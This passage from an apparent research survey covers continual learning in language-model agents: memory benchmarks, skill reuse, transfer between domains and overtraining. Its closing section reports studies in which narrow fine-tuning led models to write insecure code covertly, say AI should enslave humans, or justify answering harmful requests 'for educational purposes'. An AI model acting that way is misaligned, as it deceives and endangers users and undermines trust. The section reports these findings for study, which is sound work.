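| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

(Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.)

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE, and it beat notes with two of the three models. But Mem0 did as well as full history with the same model and at the same cost, and the difference between Claude Code and full history is well within the margin of error. The margins are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once.

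In the radio task, the agent must report every channel in a band, but each scan shows only the transmitters active at the time. A stateless agent scored about 19.8 out of 90. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 with its full history but 19.8 with the memory system ACE, so ACE's playbook added practically nothing.

On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same twelve systems. Full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tied for the highest gain, 24.1%. GPT-5.4 with notes had a gain of 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. The page and the paper give identical raw scores for the radio task, so they probably combine the tasks differently. The leaderboard has no model newer than April 2026, although Snorkel AI's lists for other benchmarks already include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

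### When the database changes

The database task tests what happens when an agent's memory goes out of date. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer after $q$ queries earns

$$r = 1-\frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Early on, the agent might discover that a column called "prc" holds prices, and that electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars.

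Suppose a question asks for the average price of certain electronics. A stateless agent might need five queries to find the right table, column and unit, which scores 0.67. An agent that remembers these needs only one query and scores 0.93, so memory raises the score by about 0.27.

After question 20, the researchers add updated electronics prices to the database in a new column, "prc_v2", and leave the old column in place. An agent that trusts its memory queries the old column, gets a plausible number and answers wrongly, earning nothing. A stateless agent has to look through the columns anyway, and if it notices the new one, it again earns 0.67. The agent with memory is then 0.67 behind on this question, as much as memory gained on two and a half earlier questions. If it had used one extra query to list the columns, it would have earned 0.87, still more than the stateless agent.

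The migration also renames a table of musical instrument attributes. This change is less dangerous because, unlike a query that uses the old price column, a query that uses the old table name fails, so the agent immediately learns that something is wrong.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Still, all twelve systems scored higher with memory over the 40 questions, by 2.4 to 13.9 points out of 40, so memory can evidently hurt performance on some questions and still improve it overall.

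In other tasks, memory did net harm. Sixteen of the 72 combinations of system and task had a negative gain, all of them in poker, survival estimates or bug fixing. The largest loss was in poker, where the opponent changes four times. One opponent calls every bet, another folds unless it has a strong hand, and a third bets aggressively. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard stake) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with notes. The score without memory was probably not a fluke, since Sonnet's baselines for the other two kinds of memory were 317 and 285. The notes may have led Sonnet to use tactics suited to one opponent against another.

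Agents also failed to use knowledge they had. In one of the medical studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Although the agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates, which earned it almost nothing. In the sales task, another agent let the latest result outweigh everything it knew about long-run demand. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed and forecast flat sales for five years, then forecast growth of about 16% a year after the next round of feedback.

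### Old knowledge and recent feedback

Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has only its earlier knowledge to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, where it has had some feedback from the new environment. (This isn't the plasticity of a trained network, since no weights change.) If $f$ is the share of problems that come first in their environment, then

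$$\hat g = f\,\frac{\bar r^{\,sf}_{\text{first}}-\bar r^{\,sl}_{\text{first}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,sl}} + (1-f)\,\frac{\bar r^{\,sf}_{\text{rest}}-\bar r^{\,sl}_{\text{rest}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,sl}}$$

Suppose the stateless agent always scores 0.2 on the database questions, and the stateful agent scores 0.1 on the first question in each version of the database and 0.6 on the others. Two of the 40 questions are the first in their version, so $f = 0.05$. Stability is then −0.6%, plasticity is 47.5%, and the total gain is 46.9%.

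Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the highest stability, while full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability. So notes seem to help an agent carry general lessons across a change, while full history seems to help it adapt to the current environment. But the formula makes stability small whenever changes are rare, as in the example, so a system's stability shouldn't be compared with its own plasticity. One of the "first" problems is also the first in the whole series, when the agent has nothing to remember.

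### Whether a series offers anything to reuse

An agent may gain nothing from earlier tasks because it failed to learn from them or because they contained nothing useful for the new ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for stringing tasks together without analysing how they are related. Results from such streams can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their benchmark uses controlled streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks, designed so that the agent can combine what it learned earlier. For a similar reason, Asawa and colleagues did not build their series from existing benchmarks, whose problems are meant to be independent.

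*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 100 connected tasks in each of five fields so that difficulty and opportunities to reuse skills both increase along the sequence. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field. Stronger models benefited more from writing down skills. Weaker ones accumulated many narrow skills, each tied to a particular task, which suggests that they recorded what they had done without generalizing from it. *ContinualSkillBench* concludes that agents still can't reliably turn experience into skills that transfer.

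### A faster start, but seldom a better result

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (November 2026) tested five machine-learning research agents on nine series of three to five tasks, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data. The agents had 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and submit solutions. One version kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started each task with an empty workspace.

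Each solution received a score from 0 to 100 on hidden data. The measure of speed was the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until its first valid solution.

| Agent | Final score without memory | Change in first solution | Change in speed measure | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
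| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

All five agents worked faster with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. Across the agents, memory gave an average advantage of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 points at the deadline.

Agents with memory were faster mostly because they reached a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory, which is 31% of the time available. With solutions that score around 70, that head start alone adds about 21 points, its entire gain. When Qin and colleagues measured each agent from its first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage. So the agents seem to have benefited from reusing working code and knowing the set-up, with little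 sign that they became better at improving a solution.

The researchers also varied the time limit on one series with GPT-5.6-Sol. Memory helped less as the limit rose from 15 to 60 minutes, because the agent without memory had time to catch up. The researchers ran most comparisons only once. In three repeats with GPT-5.6-Sol, the speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average of 6.1, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

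To test whether the content of the memory mattered, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task and passed on only "insight cards", on which the agent had written what it had learned, the evidence for it and when it applied. Agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Giving agents unrelated cards resembles training a network on shuffled labels, since the cards supply the same kind of text without the relevant knowledge.

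Relevant cards improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points compared with unrelated cards, but lowered all three agents' scores on the speed measure. Sonnet 4.6's first solutions were instead 2.9 points worse, and its speed score was 25.6 points better. Final scores hardly changed for three of the agents and fell for GPT-5.6-Sol. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet working with a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have chosen. The test covered only one series of tasks, but it gives no reason to think relevant lessons reliably improve results.

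### Practice on simple jobs

Experience made a much bigger difference in a simulated household. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents do chores by choosing actions from a list. A basic task might be putting a cup on a table, and an advanced task combines several such chores. Their October 2026 results cover four harnesses with two models each. Without practice, agents completed 3% to 12% of advanced tasks (8% on average). After two related basic tasks, they completed 16% to 52% (35% on average) with the full record of those tasks in the prompt, and 22% to 38% (30% on average) with a written summary of the skills they had learned.

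Practising one basic task helped considerably, and adding more brought no consistent improvement, so I suspect that much of what the agents learned was how the simulation works. For example, an agent has to walk to a cup and look at it before picking it up, and practice on any chore would teach this pattern. Knowing it helps because an advanced task allows only three steps more than the shortest route. Testing agents that had practised unrelated chores would show how much of the benefit came from skills specific to the basic tasks.

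The Continual Learning Exam, from October 2026, uses more realistic work but provides less evidence about reuse. It has 120 tasks from professions such as finance and chip design. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise failed work once, and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Across the 17 systems, feedback and the chance to revise raised the assignment pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

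These scores reflect both ability and learning. The CLE Team note that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would require a matched run in which the harness is reset before each task, and the published results don't include one. The completion rate is also low partly because a single failure ends the task. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached and 70% of the fifth.

### Lessons that fit only the old tasks

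Engineers can use an optimiser, a program that repeatedly tests an agent and rewrites its prompt or harness, instead of leaving the agent to keep its own notes. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested three optimisers in July 2026 on hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each optimiser first improved a GPT-5.5 agent using 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those tasks and ten new ones, let the optimiser work on all 22, and tested the agent again.

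| Optimiser | First 12 tasks | All 22, before further work | All 22, after further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA, which rewrites the prompt after reflecting on the agent's attempts, improved the agent on the first tasks but made it slightly worse overall once new ones arrived. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness made more general repairs to the code, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and these worked well on new tasks too. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this also screens out shortcuts that work on only one task.

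The samples are very small, with two trials per task for each agent, so GEPA's deficit across all 22 tasks is a single success out of 44. If the results on the first 12 tasks carried over unchanged, the agents passed 70% of the new tasks' trials with Meta Harness, 65% with RELAI-VCL, 50% with no optimiser and 35% with GEPA. On that assumption, RELAI-VCL was not the best on new tasks alone. The three researchers work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

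Skill files can help when an agent adapts them to the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026) reports that looking up and refining skill files raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 57.7% to 65.5%. The paper tested skill files in general, not only what an agent had learned from its own work.

### Is memory enough, or must the weights change?

Some researchers expect notes and longer contexts to provide most of what people want from continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that models are getting better at using their notes and will improve further as developers train them for it. It acknowledges that some models still treat every note as important. In its example, Kimi K2.5 always brings up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignores it.

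*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues for changing the weights. Current models learn a great deal in training and can hold hundreds of pages in context, but nothing moves knowledge from the context into the weights, so what a model works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Saved notes partly address this by preserving facts, but it is less clear that they can give a model an ability it lacks.

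*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares prompt-based and weight-based methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. GEPA and ACE change only the prompt text. Four other methods train the weights, and two compress information into small added components or temporary weight changes. The best method depended on what was changing.

The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. With GEPA, its financial accuracy rose by almost 40%, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

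The results were different for facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, which trains by trial and error, learned some new facts without this loss, improving by an average of 1.6 points.

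In the third test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. With self-distillation, its accuracy on years it had not yet trained on rose to about 62%, while that accuracy fell with GEPA, ACE and GRPO. Fewer future years remained as training advanced, so some of that rise may reflect which years were left to predict.

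In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0%. The smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so its improvement shows that training can supply a missing ability, but not that the model could have acquired it from its own experience.

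The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. That may be true of a model with 8 billion weights, but larger models make better use of text. The comparison also omits the simplest form of memory, keeping the full history, which did best in Continual Learning Bench. That benchmark tested no method that changes the weights, so the strongest memory methods and the strongest weight-changing methods have not been compared on the same tasks.

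*Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on continual learning, proposes that an agent adapt quickly through its context and a long-term memory, and from time to time consolidate what it has learned into its weights, in a process loosely modelled on sleep. Progress & Compress divides the work between its two networks in a similar way. An agent built like this would need to check its notes before training on them, because it can easily delete a wrong note about a price column, but removing the same error from its weights is much harder.

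## Does general knowledge carry over to distant domains?

Schools once taught Latin partly because teachers believed it trained the mind. This theory, called formal discipline, holds that hard practice in one subject strengthens general faculties, such as memory and reasoning, for every other subject. In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued instead that practice in one activity helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. In one of their experiments, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, and only part of their improvement carried over to other shapes.

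Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between situations that share many elements, from far transfer, between very different ones. Using car-driving skills to drive a van is near transfer, and using chess skills in business strategy would be far transfer. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and tasks that look unrelated can share something important. For example, working in small steps and checking each one helps in both mathematics and programming.

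Menghi, Kacar and Penny (2021), in *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, tested whether learning carries over between tasks that share a hidden element. They showed 80 people pairs of pies with some slices coloured red. People first learned to predict sun or rain from the pies, then heads or tails. The answers depended on either the sum of the red slices or the difference between the two pies. When both tasks used the same quantity, people either did better on the second task or showed a correlation between their scores on the two, depending on which quantity it was. A network with a single unit in its first layer behaved similarly if training also protected its old weights. With two units in that layer, the benefit disappeared, perhaps because the network no longer had to use the same feature for both tasks.

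### What pretraining changes

Thorndike and Woodworth could measure what practice with rectangles added. This is harder with a large language model, because it was trained on text about mathematics, medicine and law before its first task. If it improves at medicine after training on mathematics, it may have learned something useful from the mathematics, or it may just have become better at using medical knowledge it already had.

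Let $P$ be the pretrained model, $A$ the earlier domain, $B$ the new one, and $S_B$ the score on $B$. A researcher can make two comparisons:

$$\Delta_{\text{before}} = S_B(P \to A) - S_B(P)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{after}} = S_B(P \to A \to B) - S_B(P \to B)$$

Suppose a pretrained model scores 40% on mathematics, and 60% after training on logic puzzles. The first comparison, before and after the puzzles, gives a gain of 20 points. The second comparison measures the model after it has also trained directly on mathematics, and its scratch baseline is the same pretrained model trained on mathematics without the puzzles. If both reach 80%, the second comparison gives a gain of zero. In that case, the puzzles probably brought out an ability that the mathematics training would have brought out anyway.

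### Training on mathematics alone

Most studies of language models make only the first comparison. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate a larger model's correct worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and training made the ones with correct answers more likely.

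| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but supervised training made it much worse at following instructions and somewhat worse at coding. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 models that other groups had released.

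A transferability index summarises the results by dividing the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, by far the highest of the three models. Its index is so high mainly because it improved very little in mathematics, which makes the divisor small.

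The planning test also accounts for most of the index. Without it, the index falls from about 80 to 15 for reinforcement learning and to about zero for the supervised model in the table. The planning gain itself is doubtful. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 54.3 on ACPBench for the same pretrained model before any further training, instead of 10.7. A pretrained model often gives unfocused answers or uses the wrong format, so its score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and read its answers. Much of the apparent far transfer to planning may come from the model learning to finish with a clear answer.

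A plausible cause of the remaining difference between the methods is that supervised training raises the probability of the teacher's words even if the model would hardly ever have chosen them. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can only favour solutions the model already produces. Huan and colleagues asked their models for a resignation email, which requires no mathematics. The reinforcement-trained model made only 14 word choices that the original model would have ranked lower. The supervised model made 158, and many of these were "Wait" or "Alternatively", as if it were solving a problem.

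### How long the training lasts

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier researchers stopped supervised training too soon. They trained the same Qwen model on 20,480 long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar improvement in mathematics, with small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, scores in several other domains dipped at first, then recovered and ended above their starting levels. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. During the dip, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring dead ends.

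Both repetition and the number of training steps mattered. With 640 steps of the same size, eight passes through 2,500 solutions led to a score of 59.9% on science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 solutions.

The subject of the solutions seems to matter less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's coding score rose to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%, although the game involves neither subject. But low-quality mathematics solutions lowered the coding score to 20.4%. Thorndike and Woodworth would probably say that the common element is procedural, such as trying an approach, checking it and backing up. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without solving more problems.

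*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that supervised models generalise well when their training includes varied prompts and worked reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning harms performance outside mathematics less than supervised training does, but that its gains there are also limited.

### The same problems, a different model

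Cheng and colleagues gave nearly the same mathematics problems to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows how reinforcement learning changed their scores, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
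| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

On four of the five tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. So whether learning mathematics helps with planning depends on the model as well as on the two subjects. The models also differed at the start, since Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Even for Qwen, the results disagree with those of Huan and colleagues, who found a slight improvement in following instructions.

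Supervised training again did more damage, and Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. But the training lasted only one and a half passes through the data, so both models may have been in the dip that Ren and colleagues describe. They also trained only on mathematics, without the variety of prompts that *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* recommends. Both supervised models scored zero on one set of science questions, possibly because they had learned to reason at length and reached the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer before they finished.

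To explain why training on one subject can help or hurt another, Cheng and colleagues treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Suppose there is one training problem, $x$. The probability of choosing strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

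where $c$ measures how much the features of the two problems overlap. Say the model is equally likely to use algebra or to try every case, and training on $x$ raises algebra to 90%. On a new problem with $c = 1$, algebra also rises to 90%, and with $c = 0.5$ it rises to 75%. This helps if algebra works there. If only trying every case works, the chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50% to 10% or 25%. The harm comes from similar features that call for different answers, as in the simpler networks discussed earlier.

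### New abilities or old ones made more frequent

If training only makes a pretrained model's existing strategies more common, the original model should solve the same problems as the trained one, given enough attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% at least once and the trained model solved 83.3%, a difference of two problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

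*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a similar gain across domains. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the share of hard math olympiad problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Such gains still don't prove that a model has acquired a new ability. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, its chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even if its strategy hasn't changed. Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods in Qwen's solutions before and after training. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

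### With and without an earlier domain

Yang, Wang and colleagues made both comparisons with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They used reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles.

Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 25.7 points, but training on logic also raised it by 24.2 points, science by 20.8 and puzzles by 18.2. On the logic test, the model reached 97.7% after logic training but stayed at or below 33% after training in any other domain. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but few logic problems of this kind, so almost any training could bring out the mathematical ability it already had.

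They then trained the model on one domain followed by another, and compared it with a copy that trained only on the second.

| Earlier domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 20.2 |
| Mathematics | – | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Science | −5.0 | – | −7.6 | +1.7 |
| Logic | +0.1 | −0.2 | – | +0.1 |
| Puzzles | −3.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | – |

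(The lower rows show the change in percentage points on the second domain.)

Most of the apparent transfer disappears once the model trains on the target domain itself. Science training alone raised the mathematics score by 20.8 points, but a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 5 points lower than one trained only on mathematics. Across the 12 pairs of domains, training on another domain first lowered the final score by an average of 1.2 points. Extra training alone doesn't explain the harm, because training on logic first barely changed the final score in any other domain.

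This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one small model. The published scores have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The experiment also measured only final accuracy, so an earlier domain might still have made the second one faster to learn. The language-model agents in the last section gained mostly by learning faster.

### Robots on tasks they had not practised

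The same question applies to pretrained robot models. *Simple Recipe Works* (March 2026) trained such models on four or five simulated tasks in sequence, using reinforcement learning with LoRA adapters, then tested them on tasks left out of that sequence.

| Tasks | Held-out success before | After tasks in sequence | After all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a bowl from various places to a plate | 51.5% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
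| Putting groceries in a basket | 19.6% | 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Longer household jobs | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| Putting objects on a plate | 40.0% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Using kitchen fittings and appliances | 18.8% | 21.5% | 20.8% |

Practising the tasks in sequence improved held-out success in all five series, and in four of them it did slightly better than practising all the tasks together. The first column already includes what the model learned in pretraining, so the improvement must come from the later practice. But in a variant of the bowl series where the camera moved from task to task, held-out success fell by 0.6 points.

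This is near transfer, though. In the grocery series, the robot practised with tomato sauce, butter and milk and was tested with ketchup and salad dressing. In the kitchen series, it practised turning on a tap and then had to turn one off. The study doesn't test whether handling groceries helps a robot fold laundry, or whether practice makes a held-out task faster to learn.

The improvement also depended on combining reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large pretrained network. In the bowl series, held-out success fell to 1.1% when the model learned from demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. It fell to zero without LoRA, and also with a much smaller network that had little pretraining. The result without LoRA may exaggerate LoRA's importance, because the researchers kept the same step size when they trained all the weights, and a step that suits a small adapter can be far too large for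 a whole network.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

General knowledge can help with new tasks, but more pretraining sometimes makes a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general tests.

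They call this catastrophic overtraining. If $L(T)$ is the model's error after pretraining on $T$ tokens, and $D(T)$ is the damage that fine-tuning does to it, the final error is

$$L_{\text{final}}(T) = L(T) + D(T)$$

Longer pretraining lowers $L$ but raises $D$, because the weights become more sensitive to change. Even random noise of a fixed size did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. The final error starts to rise once $D$ grows faster than $L$ shrinks.

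OLMo-7B didn't show the effect when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run in which the learning rate (the step size) shrank over time, so the later versions had trained with smaller steps as well as more text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, of 15 to 90 million weights, whose learning rates all shrank to zero. Longer pretraining still made these models more sensitive.

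Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless blame the shrinking steps. In the simplified network used earlier to explain loss of plasticity, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The error grows if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, so large steps keep a network out of sharply curved regions. The limit is 200 for steps of 0.01 and 2,000 for steps of 0.001. If pretraining ends with small steps at a curvature of 1,000 and fine-tuning begins with steps of 0.01, each step multiplies the error in that direction by −9. Language models use more complicated optimizers, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

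In their experiments, models fine-tuned with smaller steps kept more of their general abilities, even when they learned the new material equally well. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that shrinking the steps improves a model's pretraining scores but makes the model harder to adapt. This could be compatible with the small-model results, because a longer run with shrinking steps spends more time taking small steps.

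*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less damage when a model moves gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or keeps training on some of the old text. So the damage seems to come at least partly from how engineers switch between stages, which they can change without giving up the knowledge gained from extra pretraining.

Much of the damage is also forgetting, since the general tests measure abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The lower score on following instructions is closer to negative transfer, because it measures performance on the new task. When Springer and colleagues taught the models to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill while the old ones got worse. Both comparisons are with a model that had somewhat less pretraining, which is very different from a model that had none.

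### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

Training on a narrow task can also spread bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, some saying that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The behaviour did not spread when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions.

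Useful training can have a milder effect of this kind. Ren and colleagues found that the long mathematics solutions that improved their models' coding and science also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The models' reasoning included justifications for answering, such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning, so learning to reason at length probably contributed to it.

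Emergent misalignment is a kind of far transfer, but it isn't negative transfer in the sense used here, because the model fine-tuned to write insecure code wasn't learning a new task when it gave hostile answers. It had answered such questions acceptably before the fine-tuning, so the change is closer to forgetting, although the model may still be able to answer them well. A test for negative transfer would train this model and a copy without the fine-tuning on the same new task.
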